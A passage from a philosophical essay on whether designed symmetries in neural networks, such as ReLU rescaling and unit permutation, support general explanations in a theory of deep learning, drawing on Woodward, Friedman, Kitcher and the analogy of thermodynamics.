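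Swapping and rescaling don't fit neatly into either of López's categories. Engineers chose ReLU for its speed and simplicity, and theorists later worked out its symmetries from the known equations. This resembles discovery, which López describes as finding a symmetry among the consequences of established laws. But physicists established those laws through observation, whereas someone chose the network's equations.

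### General, or only common

The remaining objection is that a designed symmetry covers only the networks that have it. Woodward gives a reason to discount this when explaining a particular network. A rule about one type of spring may hold across a wide range of stretches and many changes in the spring's surroundings. The rule explains that spring's force equally well whether the universe contains one such spring or billions. Woodward calls the number of systems a rule covers its scope, and distinguishes this from the range of changes under which the rule holds.

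Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher disagree. They hold that explanations work by bringing many facts under one pattern, so a rule that covers more cases explains more. On their view, an architecture's popularity would improve the explanations that depend on it. Oddly, this implies that if engineers abandoned ReLU, the explanation of why an existing ReLU network conserved w² − a² would become less valuable, even though nothing about that network had changed.

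The scope of an explanation matters to anyone who wants a theory of deep learning as a whole. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is possible partly because the same phenomena appear in many different networks. But they observe that these phenomena have become more common as engineers have settled on similar methods. Some of the agreement between networks may therefore come from similar design choices. Rescaling symmetry, for example, became more or less common as engineers changed their preferred activation function.

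Permutation symmetry has lasted longer, and nearly all standard networks still treat the units in a layer alike. This may be because computer chips are fastest when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, so giving every unit its own activation function would slow the computation. If that is the main reason, the symmetry is widespread because of another designed object, the chip, and different chips could make it less common.

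To find out whether a phenomenon is general, researchers have to build networks that differ from the usual designs. If the phenomenon persists after they remove a symmetry, the symmetry was not necessary for it, no matter how many networks had both. The approximate interchangeability that Bürgin and colleagues found persists through more changes to a network's design than exact permutation symmetry does, but it may hold for fewer kinds of data because it depends on duplicated information in the images.

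Theories about artefacts have become general before. Simon and colleagues mention steam engines, which helped to motivate thermodynamics, a theory that now explains much more than engines. The thermodynamic limit on an engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures the engine works between, so it applies to engines of every design. The rule that gradient flow conserves w² − ka² holds for more than one activation function, but it still requires a particular kind of unit and a particular way of training.
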